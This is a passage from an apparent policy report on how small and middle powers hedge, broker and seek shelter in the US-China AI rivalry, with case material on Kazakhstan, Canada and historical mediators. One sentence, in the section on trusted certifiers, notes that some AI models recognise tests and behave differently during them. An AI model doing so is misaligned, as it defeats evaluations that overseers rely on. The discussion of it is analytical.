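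RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described the American pressure in September, but Kazakhstan did not give way. RUSI still listed it as a member of both groups on 22 October. The Astana Times wrote on 9 November that the State Department had not sent the letter and might still change the wording, though it may have been repeating what Reuters reported in August. The article also said that Kazakhstan's government had not commented publicly and was still working with both sides.

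Washington has good reasons to hesitate over expelling Kazakhstan. Doing so would deprive Pax Silica of a source of minerals and could make the country more dependent on China. The leak may also have conveyed the warning without the letter being sent. No other Pax Silica signatory had joined WAICO by late October, but none had joined before the leak either, so this is weak evidence that the warning worked.

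The United States can also make membership more attractive. It has signed a further Pax Silica declaration with nine partners, alongside a proposed fund of $250 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The fund is small next to the $10 billion planned for Ekibastuz. The United States can probably put the most pressure on Kazakhstan through the export licence for the chips, which it can refuse without expelling any member.

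### When does hedging stop working?

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios that middle powers could face, depending on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. They call these scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

The worst scenario for a hedging state is Chokepoint World, in which AI progress is fast and the gap between American and Chinese models is large. A few American companies make rapid gains by using huge amounts of compute. They keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training cheaper models on their models' outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and Chinese models fall further behind. American models become powerful enough at hacking and military work that security agencies want to keep them in the United States.

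Suppose, for illustration, that access to the best American models is worth 100 a year to a small state, and that a Chinese open-weight model kept in reserve as a hedge would be worth 80. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing American access for the year, the expected loss is 10 without the reserve model and 2 with it. The hedge is therefore worth 8 and covers 80 percent of the expected loss.

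Now suppose the gap widens until the reserve model is worth only 20, and the chance of a cut-off rises to 30 percent. The expected loss is 30 without the reserve and 24 with it. A government should still keep the reserve if it costs less than 6, but it now covers only a fifth of the loss. Hedging fails here because the backup gets worse as the government becomes more likely to need it.

These two changes could easily happen together. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that progress that depends on ever more compute may be fast and also widen the leader's advantage. Even if a backup model stays six months behind the best models, it will be much weaker by comparison when they are improving quickly.

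Hedging is easier in the other combinations. If progress is fast but the gap is small, a state can switch models without losing much, provided it has the chips and engineers to keep up. If progress is slow and the gap is large, a state has a poor backup but more time to negotiate for access. Hedging is easiest, but also least important, when progress is slow and the gap is small. In late 2026 progress was fast and the gap fairly small, judging by Brookings' reporting on Chinese open-weight models.

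The gap also matters more for some uses than for others. A tax office can translate its forms with last year's model, but a cyber defence agency can't rely on that model if attackers have this year's, because its success depends on how its tools compare with theirs. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht thinks a country is likely enough to need the very best AI for at least some purposes that no responsible middle power should give up access to it. A state that hedges most of its everyday AI use can therefore still be exposed in the areas where a failure would do the most harm.

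Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that a middle power in Chokepoint World may do best to find a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. But such positions take a long time to build. Taiwan's strength in semiconductors rests on investments that began more than forty years ago. Hedging can give a country time, as South Korea's exemptions did, but the country has to use that time to build something others need.

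An agreement between the United States and China would also weaken hedgers, because each power could stop worrying that they would turn to the other. If the agreement limited access to chips or models, a small state might lose both suppliers at once. Such an agreement didn't look close in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on nothing of significance, as Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). Still, if a small state wants the two powers to restrain frontier AI, getting its wish would reduce its own room for manoeuvre.

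### What Chatham House and Brookings advise

Chatham House sets out four strategies for middle powers. A country can specialise in something the AI industry needs, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It can align with one superpower and bargain for good terms, as the United Arab Emirates did by offering the United States capital and energy in return for data centres and advanced models. It can pool costs and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining technology from several foreign suppliers with its own systems in the areas that matter most.

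Chatham House recommends hedging for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the money and expertise to manage several systems and face no immediate threat to their existence. It advises them to:

- require government suppliers to use systems that work with competitors' products
- build independent capacity only for critical uses such as defence and essential infrastructure
- set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers before a cut-off happens

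It also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious.

Japan is an odd example, however. Chatham House describes it as using Nvidia chips, American cloud services and Japanese models, with no Chinese supplier. This mix protects Japan against a failure by one company and partly against Washington, but it isn't hedging between the United States and China in Kuik's sense.

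Brookings recommends a collective strategy it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as computing centres and large training runs, while each country kept control of how it used the results. They would stay in Pax Silica for supply chains and protection against Chinese pressure while building their own capacity in models, data and cloud services. Their governments would promise to buy from one another to give new suppliers reliable customers. Brookings recommends that they concentrate on industrial AI and robotics for uses such as hospitals and power grids, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price.

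Timing explains some of the difference between the two. Chatham House published its paper in February 2026 and updated it in March, before Washington cut off access to any American models. Brookings wrote in September, after the June withdrawal and the draft letter, and it pays more attention to American pressure. It warns that Washington might respond to such a coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage members. In response, it proposes stockpiling chips, making software easy to move between providers and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

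The Brookings plan would probably protect its members better if it worked, since it would create a third source of technology. But it would cost several hundred billion dollars, which Brookings admits is far more than the tens of billions that European and national programmes can plausibly provide. A country the size of Singapore or Switzerland couldn't start such a coalition, but it could join as a customer and contribute researchers.

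Leicht and Ball (2026) offer different advice in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that did this well would get more out of American models each year, but would also lose more if Washington withdrew them.

Chatham House's precautions would help such a country, and they are cheap enough for a small state to take without waiting for a coalition. A government can test a reserve model, write portability into its contracts and practise switching suppliers. None of this requires joining WAICO, so Washington would have less reason to object. These steps would have kept most public services running through the eighteen days of June 2026, but they would not replace a frontier model in Chokepoint World.

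## When can a small state broker between rival powers?

A hedging government's ties with Washington and Beijing might also be useful to the two powers. If they wanted to limit frontier AI but didn't trust each other, a country on good terms with both could host their talks, carry their messages, draft a compromise or check that both sides kept to it. Small countries have done all four jobs before. They did best when both rivals already wanted an agreement, and could do little when one didn't.

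### Four jobs for a broker

Hosting talks is the easiest way to broker. The host supplies a venue, security and visas for both delegations, and keeps what it hears confidential. Dozens of countries can do this, so hosting brings prestige but little influence over the outcome.

A small state can be useful as a messenger when two governments refuse to meet. It needs access to decision-makers in both capitals, and diplomats who can explain a proposal as well as deliver it. One side will eventually ask whether the other is serious, and the small state will need an answer that both sides have reason to believe.

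A small state acting as drafter writes text that each rival would reject if it came from the other. This gives the small state more influence over the content, because the rivals start from its wording instead of their own. For an AI agreement, the drafter would need engineers as well as lawyers, since a badly written limit on training could miss the models that worried the negotiators.

Verifying is the most demanding job. The other three are mostly over when the parties sign, but a verifier works for as long as the agreement lasts. The verifier needs technical staff, equipment and a legal right to enter places that both powers would rather keep closed.

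### Why a messenger who only wants peace may not be believed

In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's generals to withdraw from the Falkland Islands. His envoy told their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight, but Galtieri answered that it wouldn't. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign. The Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

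In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have urged Argentina to withdraw even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia and had no reason to recommend surrender unless the threat was real. Kydd mentions a rival account in which Russia had stopped siding with Milošević by then and the invasion threat mattered little, so the Kosovo case is not conclusive.

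A mediator that favours nobody and only wants peace has the same problem as Haig. Kydd shows this with a model in which one power, the listener, must decide how much to offer a rival that may or may not be willing to fight. The numbers below follow from his formulas and illustrative values.

The listener holds 60 percent of a disputed prize worth 1. A conflict would give it a 40 percent chance of winning the whole prize, but would also do it damage worth 0.3. The damage to the rival is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The rival would rather fight than accept the present division if that damage is below 0.2, so there is an even chance that it is resolved to fight. The mediator has evidence about whether the rival is resolved, but the evidence is right only 60 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the listener believes the mediator.

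| What the mediator privately thinks | What it says | Share the listener offers the rival | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is weak | "Weak" | 50% | 20% |
| The rival is weak | "Resolved" | 58% | 3% |
| The rival is resolved | "Resolved" | 58% | 5% |
| The rival is resolved | "Weak" | 50% | 30% |

A mediator that cares only about avoiding conflict will say "resolved" regardless of what it believes, because the listener will then offer more, which lowers the risk of conflict. The listener can work this out, so it ignores the mediator, offers 55 percent, and faces a 12.5 percent risk of conflict.

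A mediator that also wants the listener to keep a large share has a reason to report that the rival is weak when it believes this. If conflict harms the mediator as much as it harms the listener, the mediator will be truthful when it cares about the listener's share between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the listener does. If it cares less than that, it will keep the peace by exaggerating the rival's resolve. If it cares more, it will encourage the listener to hold out even against a rival that is ready to fight.

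However, a believable mediator does not necessarily prevent conflict. With a truthful mediator, the risk of conflict is 20 percent half the time and 5 percent the other half, which again averages 12.5 percent. The listener gains a little because it chooses better when to take risks. If the mediator's evidence were right 90 percent of the time, the average risk would fall to 5 percent. The mediator would then need to care only 0.17 times as much about the listener's share as the listener does, so a well-informed mediator can be much closer to neutral.

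Good information is hard to get, though, because each side has a reason to bluff to the mediator as well as to its rival. Kydd notes that powers such as the United States and Russia can check what they are told with their intelligence services. Most small states have much less intelligence capacity. He also points out that people who know a government well often come to share its outlook, which makes them less believable to its opponents.

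### When impartiality helps

Rivals can also fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat. Kydd studied this problem in a working paper, *The Honest Broker* (2005), and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bias.

In this model, two sides each decide whether to keep an agreement. Each gets 1 if both keep it and 0 if neither does. A side that cheats a partner who cooperates gets an amount b, which only it knows, and the partner suffers a loss. A side is trustworthy if its b is 1 or less, since it then gains nothing by cheating. Two trustworthy sides may still refuse to cooperate. For example, a side with a b of 0.5 that would lose 2 if the other cheated will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 80 percent likely to cooperate. A mediator that vouches for each side to the other can raise their confidence above that level.

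Both sides will believe the mediator only if it would sometimes warn them against the deal. Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth 10 to the mediator, no agreement is worth 0, and one that either side secretly breaks is worth −20. At a 90 percent chance that both will comply, vouching for them is worth 7 on average. At 50 percent it is worth −5, so the mediator warns them against the deal. A mediator that didn't mind if they cheated would value a broken agreement at 0 and would vouch for them however likely they were to cheat.

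A biased mediator can be honest with the side it favours but not with the other side, because it would be happy to see the other side cooperate while the favoured side cheated. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) concludes that to be honest with both sides in a single negotiation, a mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not be too averse to conflict. A mediator that expects to mediate again can be honest despite limited bias, because it wants to keep its reputation for honesty.

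Talks about AI would probably involve problems of both resolve and trust. A warning that Beijing will walk out unless Washington relaxes its chip controls concerns resolve, and an American ally would be the best country to deliver it in Washington. Whether either power would secretly keep training larger models is a question of trust. Trust is the harder problem for a restraint regime, because one side could gain a great deal by cheating while the other held back. Kydd's later model therefore fits most of the broker's work better.

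A small state that depends on neither power should meet the later model's main condition fairly easily, since it would have reason to fear either one gaining a secret lead. A state that relies on one power for protection may not mind that power cheating, so the other power has no reason to trust the state's word. A government so afraid of an AI race that it would welcome any agreement would also be a poor broker, because it would be tempted to vouch for a bad one.

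### Algeria and the American hostages

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. A mission by the UN secretary-general failed in January 1980, and a UN commission failed in March. In September, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, named four conditions for releasing the hostages. Algeria announced in early November that it would act as intermediary. Iran and the United States had both asked it to, according to the text in Schlager Group's *Algiers Accords* (1981).

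Algeria had diplomatic relations with both countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages* adds that its revolutionary past gave it standing in Tehran, while its main oil markets and financial ties were in the West.

Washington and Tehran had no direct contact during the negotiations. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who worked on the settlement, recalls in ADST's oral history *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that American lawyers cut a 25-page agreement on settling financial claims to about eight pages. The Algerian mediators had them shorten it again because they didn't think the Iranians could handle eight pages of legal language. The final version was three and a half pages. Algeria issued the settlement as its own declarations, which each government accepted separately, so neither had to sign a joint document with the other.

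Much of the bargaining was about Iranian money that the United States had frozen, and the head of Algeria's central bank joined the team, as the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis* recounts. Algeria shared the work with other institutions. The Bank of England certified that it held $7.955 billion for Iran, which was the agreed trigger for releasing the hostages. A tribunal in The Hague, with three American, three Iranian and three neutral judges, took over the claims. Rivals negotiating about AI could divide the work similarly, with one country carrying messages and another checking compliance.

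Iran freed the hostages on 20 January 1981, 79 days after Algeria's announcement and minutes after Ronald Reagan became president. Algeria's diplomats were clearly skilled, but they also started at a favourable moment. Iran had already decided to bargain, had been at war with Iraq since September, and faced a deadline because President Carter was leaving office.

Algeria had earlier helped Iran and Iraq settle a border dispute with a 1975 treaty. Iraq renounced the treaty shortly before the two countries went to war in 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Algerians may be asked to mediate in Gulf war* (1981).

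### Helsinki and Belgrade

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe brought both Cold War blocs into the same negotiations. It produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 countries made commitments on borders, human rights and economic cooperation. Four neutral countries, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, worked with non-aligned countries such as Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus to find compromises. Nuenlist writes in *Expanding East–West Dialog Beyond Bloc Division* that historians generally agree the four neutrals played a crucial part.

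Switzerland hosted much of the negotiation of the Helsinki Accords in Geneva, and its diplomats mediated when talks were close to stalling. But the Swiss historian Thomas Bürgisser says in Swissinfo's *50 years of the Helsinki Accords* that success depended above all on the two blocs' willingness to compromise.

The follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977–78 supports his argument. The neutral and non-aligned states arrived better organised than before, but relations between the superpowers had worsened. President Carter wanted to press the Soviet Union on human rights, and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to limit the damage the Final Act was doing at home.

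Even the agenda caused weeks of argument, which Gilde (2011) reconstructs from Austrian and Finnish archives in *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("No Neutral Mediators"). Western governments wanted to discuss past compliance separately from new proposals, while Moscow wanted one undivided item. The neutral group copied the relevant passage word for word from the Final Act and used dashes to split it into two paragraphs, but the Soviet delegation rejected the dashes.

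The group went on to negotiate nearly all the main compromises of the preparatory talks in July 1977. It then lost the initiative, and Spain and direct East-West deals settled the remaining points. The main meeting that followed ended with a short document and no substantial decisions.

Belgrade is a useful comparison with Helsinki because the brokers and the forum were largely the same, but the superpowers were less willing to make concessions. The brokers' extra experience could not make up for this. The neutral states also had aims of their own, and most were Western in their economies and ideas, so the Soviet Union had some reason to be wary of their drafts.

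### Sweden and the test ban

Sweden took on a more technical job. Since the 1950s governments had argued about whether anyone could reliably tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of scientific experts on the question. The group had members from both blocs, and Swedes chaired it for the next twenty years. It designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tried it out in large exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

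Its work became a basis for the monitoring system in the 1996 test ban treaty. The treaty is still not in force, but the monitoring network is already operating and has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

Sweden had the seismologists to make sure that verification would not be the obstacle if the superpowers came to want a test ban, though it couldn't make them want one. Sweden's approach seems a better model for AI than Algeria's few weeks of shuttle diplomacy, since governments would need proven ways to check a limit before they could rely on it.

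The Swedes had a large advantage, however, because they could study underground explosions from home without anyone's permission. The waves from an explosion travel through the whole planet, but a training run leaves no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power lines, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing, so an AI verifier would need to get inside.

### Do brokers get too much credit?

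Historians write about Algeria's mediation of the Iran hostage crisis in 1981 far more often than about the failed UN missions of 1980, which makes brokers look more effective than they are. Governments may also accept a broker mainly when they are already prepared to settle, which would have the same effect.

Suppose there are 100 disputes in which brokers make no difference at all. In 40 of them both sides are ready to settle, and 80 percent of those end in agreement. Only 10 percent of the other 60 do. If brokers work on 30 of the ready disputes and 10 of the rest, 62.5 percent of their disputes end in agreement, compared with about 22 percent of the disputes without a broker. Brokers would seem to have nearly tripled the chance of agreement.

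The same caution applies to larger studies. Fey and Ramsay cite a finding that 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator, so there are many cases to study. Kydd cites a study of civil wars in which governments and rebels were 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator. Some of that difference may reflect which wars attracted mediators. It could also understate the effect of mediation if mediators tend to take on the hardest cases.

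### Would rivals rely on a trusted certifier?

Tran explains South Korea's delaying tactics with a theory of hedging, and also offers a theory of brokerage. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, and Tran notes that even complete access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may not be enough to do so. Rivals that can't inspect each other's models know still less. Tran therefore expects authority to shift from the engineers who build models to the institutions that audit and certify them.

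Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs whose workings they don't fully understand, because clinical trials, phased approvals and later monitoring give good evidence of what the drugs do. A country with a reputation for careful procedures could offer something similar for AI, and both powers might come to depend on it.

India is Tran's example of a broker that works through language. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion. This kind of drafting can change what a declaration says, but getting governments to adopt a phrase is much easier than getting them to open a data centre.

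The theory also has a gap, because if complete access isn't enough to explain a model, a certifier can't explain it either. The certifier could still certify narrower facts, such as how many chips a laboratory used or whether a model passed an agreed set of tests. Counting chips is fairly similar to counting missiles. Test results are less reliable, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that doesn't arise when testing medicines.

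Certifying a model takes compute, skilled staff and access to the model, and access is by far the hardest to get. If a training run cost an illustrative $2 billion and thorough testing used 1 percent as much computing, the tests would cost $20 million, which Canada, Israel, Singapore or Switzerland could easily pay. Good engineers are harder to get because AI companies pay them so well, but a rich country could hire a few dozen. Neither money nor staff would get an inspector into an American or Chinese laboratory. The American order of June 2026 shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it would also have shut out a foreign certifier.

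The rivals could also do without a broker. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated their medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's sites. Switzerland provided only the location when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

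A certifier from a third country could inspect sensitive details and report only whether the laboratory had kept to the limit. Each power might allow this even if it would never admit the other's engineers, but both would have to be sure that the certifier didn't leak. Tran gives no example of rivals using a certifier in this way, so the role is possible for small states in theory, but it is not yet clear that the great powers would accept it.

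Some small states may prefer to seek influence as suppliers rather than as brokers. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends small groups of countries that each supply a different part of the AI industry, such as the wafers and lasers in optical components for advanced chips. Unlike a broker, a supplier doesn't need an invitation from both rivals. But if a coalition used its products to put pressure on one rival, its members would find it harder to act as brokers later.

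### A checklist for brokers in AI

A government considering acting as a broker could check its position against the conditions below. It can build expertise and computing capacity before anyone invites it, as Sweden did with seismology, but access depends on the two powers.

| Condition | Hosting | Carrying messages | Drafting | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals accept the broker | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
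| Both are willing to make concessions | Helpful | Helpful, and a messenger can find out | Essential | Essential |
| The broker's patron can't easily make it stop | Helpful | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| The broker would rather have no deal than one that either side secretly breaks | Not needed | Essential if it vouches for either side | Helpful | Essential |
| It has engineers who understand frontier AI | Not needed | A few | A small team | Dozens, for years |
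| It has a legal right to inspect chips, data centres and models | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| It has computing power that neither rival can cut off | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Essential for testing models |

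## Which predictions hold for Canada and Israel?

Canada and Israel would both struggle to mediate between Washington and Beijing, because American forces help to defend them and American companies sell them most of their advanced chips and AI models. But the two governments have responded to that dependence differently. Israel joined Pax Silica when it began and signed neither of the 2026 statements on controlling frontier AI. Canada signed both statements and has remained an observer in Pax Silica.

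The table gives a verdict on each of the theory's four main predictions.

| Prediction | Canada | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks shelter | Borne out. It keeps American protection and is adding European partners | Borne out. It has tied itself more closely to Washington |
| Prefers binding rules | Partly borne out. It wants international oversight but has no general AI law at home | Contradicted. It has resisted new rules on military AI |
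| Free-rides | Partly borne out. It pays for some AI safety work, but not much | Contradicted in defence. The evidence from AI is thin |
| Hedges between the United States and China | Partly borne out. It hedges in trade and hardly at all in AI | Partly borne out. It hedges only in civilian trade, and less than it used to |

### Carney's appeal to middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) summarises his themes as the end of the rules-based international order and Canada's search for strategic autonomy. DW reports that he credited American dominance with helping to provide open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security, then said "this bargain no longer works".

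That is close to a textbook description of a patron withdrawing shelter, but Canada's patron, unlike Iceland's, was also threatening it. President Trump had called Carney a "governor" and talked repeatedly of making Canada the 51st American state, while the United States still protected Canada against everyone else. Shelter theorists write mostly about patrons that abandon a small state or drag it into policies it dislikes.

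Carney said Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (Policy Options, 2026). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, nearly all American or Chinese.

Less than four weeks later, Canada and Germany signed a non-binding declaration of intent on AI in Munich and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents the alliance as a way for trusted partners to cooperate on advanced technologies.

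The alliance then became part of Canada's national AI strategy. When the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the strategy on 4 June, he promised to use the alliance to attract foreign investment and open markets for Canadian companies. He also promised a more capable Canadian AI Safety Institute and more work with allies on research, talent, compute and procurement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* adds the goal of "sovereign Canadian AI foundations", so that Canadians can trust the systems they use to operate on Canadian terms.

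Eight days after the launch, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Carney, a former central banker, compared the danger to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that Carney blamed over-reliance on certain models and added that nobody had done anything wrong. He was evidently trying to argue for more suppliers without antagonizing Washington.

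### Is Canada replacing American shelter?

Canada kept adding partners through the autumn. On 13 October it renewed an AI security partnership with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). On 30 October Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future", which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes as a common space for prosperity and economic security.

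The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) had also announced a General Security of Information Agreement with France in June. Such agreements set rules for how governments protect each other's secrets. This one could make France more willing to share a powerful model, or a warning about one, with Canada than the United States was to share intelligence with Iceland.

Canada's new partnerships add to American shelter but do not replace it. Germany, Britain, France and the EU can offer Canada money, researchers, customers and help with testing models. None of them makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips or has a model at the American frontier. Germany, Britain and the EU have also signed the Pax Silica declaration, which makes them formally closer to the American AI bloc than Canada is. An American order that cut off Canada would probably affect Canada's partners too.

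Carney does not seem to want a replacement either. At the G7 summit in June, he agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for one.

Shelter theory predicts this response from a state whose patron has become unreliable, and Iceland did something similar after 2006. The June cut-off cannot have been the original cause, because the Davos speech, the German alliance and the strategy all came before it. Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexation are better explanations. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, so it would have had reason to look for other markets even without an interest in AI.

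Canada's response to Pax Silica fits the shelter prediction less well. A small state seeking shelter should want full membership in its patron's coalition, and Canada has minerals and electricity that the coalition's members need. The Jerusalem Post cites an American fact sheet from the launch that listed Canada as a guest contributor alongside Taiwan, the EU and the OECD. The EU has since signed, but Canada has not. Canada may hope to trade its signature for something in trade talks, or it may want to avoid the kind of exclusive commitment that American officials proposed in their August draft letter.

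China has already retaliated against Canada for siding with the United States. In October 2024 Canada matched an American tariff of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars, and in 2025 China put tariffs on Canadian canola, peas, pork and seafood. Canada has also given way to American pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's new tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. After giving way so quickly, the government might find it hard to defend a safety law that American AI companies disliked.

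### How binding are the rules Canada wants?

Canada has asked for international oversight of AI more consistently than the other three countries, but its stated reasons are partly commercial. In the text of the Paris Call published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signers say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" of AI. They argue that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Cohere, Canada's leading developer of language models, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory in Montreal, also signed.

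Carney named a broader set of dangers at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and listed threats to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). His proposals were modest. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

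The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Mark Carney had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name suggests he was thinking of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate regulators. It has both American and Chinese members and works through agreed standards and mutual reviews, but it cannot compel anyone to comply. Washington and Beijing might accept such a body more readily than a treaty, but it would protect a small state much less, because a strong member could ignore it.

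Canada's record at home weakens its case for binding rules abroad. Its main AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* finds that Canada's 2026 strategy relies on voluntary compliance by companies and does not make any authority clearly responsible for oversight. The federal government does have mandatory rules for its own automated decisions, which require it to publish an impact assessment and give reasons.

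The International Criminal Court, which Canada helped to found, provides another test. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, for a decision that had allowed an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. If small states value courts that bind powerful states, Canada should have protested loudly, but Policy Options describes it as "relatively silent".

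Canada accepts more international obligations than the United States. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, the same week that Carney signed a statement proposing an international institution. The prediction about binding rules therefore partly holds for Canada, which wants rules but holds back when supporting them would mean confronting the United States, its patron.

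### Could Canada lead a safety coalition?

BetaKit reported that AI policy specialists met in Ottawa in June under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. Many wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to set limits that neither the United States nor China would set. One advocate who had talked to people at the leading American laboratories said those people doubted their own government's good faith and wanted middle powers to do more.

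Canada has some advantages. Bengio oversees the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred experts wrote, and Canada belongs to an international network for testing advanced AI. It also led the negotiations for the landmine ban. Just Security's analysis points to Canada's rules for government AI as another advantage, because they have published criteria that outsiders can check. Washington, by contrast, acted quickly and with wide discretion when it used export controls and procurement against Anthropic. Other middle powers might find it easier to copy rules like Canada's than to trust American discretion.

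The main argument against Canadian leadership is that Canada has very little to withhold. An adviser at the Ottawa meeting thought "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the necessary chips. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition first. The landmine ban is a poor precedent here, because a coalition of countries with no frontier models would have almost nothing to give up. The ban's members gave up mines they owned, so the treaty did some good even without the United States, Russia and China.

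The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, criticizes Canada for attending the 2026 AI summit in India without a working AI law. It cites a poll in which 85 percent of Canadians wanted AI regulated, so public opinion is not the obstacle. It blames industry lobbying, and counts Canada among the main targets of 260 complaints that American technology groups made to US trade negotiators about other countries' rules.

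Newman (2026), an associate fellow at Chatham House, makes the more general criticism in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies already hold much of the power Carney wants middle powers to share. That is true of frontier models, but Washington switched off two of them within hours of giving an order, so states have not lost control to companies. The criticism applies better to states with no frontier company in their jurisdiction.

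Canada's government has not claimed a leading role. When reporters asked AI minister Evan Solomon in September whether Canada was leading, he said it was working with partners and turned to domestic policy, The Canadian Press reported. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that nobody yet knows how the signers of the Paris Call will enforce it. Canada could probably contribute most by helping to work that out. It has the experts to help write common tests and a format for incident reports, which would be useful even if the United States and China stayed out.

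### What Canada contributes and where it hedges

Canada was a free rider in defence for a long time, though more because of its location than its size. The United States has to guard the approaches to North America for its own sake and could hardly leave Canada out. Canada spent less than 1.5 percent of its GDP on defence in 2024. After months of pressure from Trump, Carney promised in June 2025 to reach NATO's 2 percent target within the fiscal year.

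Canada also spends little on AI safety. It gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years when it opened the institute in 2024, or about C$10 million a year. Britain's equivalent has had about £66 million a year, roughly seven times as much relative to the size of the economy. Canada's new strategy should narrow the gap, but the government has also arranged to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to BetaKit, which is over thirty times the institute's original budget.

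This looks like mild free-riding of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described. The comparison is imperfect, because Canadian universities and charities also pay for safety research. No restraint regime exists yet, so nobody can say whether Canada would shirk its obligations under one.

Canada hedges more in trade than in AI. In January 2026 it agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a 6.1 percent tariff, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on canola and other farm goods. Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went further with China. Carney went back to China in November despite the threat. The day before meeting Xi Jinping, he said Canada could turn to Chinese carmakers if talks with Trump failed (Castillo, 2026, *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US*).

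By then Canada had regained access for more than 90 percent of the exports that had faced Chinese tariffs, worth nearly $7.5 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026). The new measures covered pork, seafood, steel, air routes and scholarships. EconoTimes reports that the two countries also renewed a currency swap between their central banks. This gives Canada a second source of emergency finance alongside its swap with the US Federal Reserve, which refused one to Iceland in 2008.

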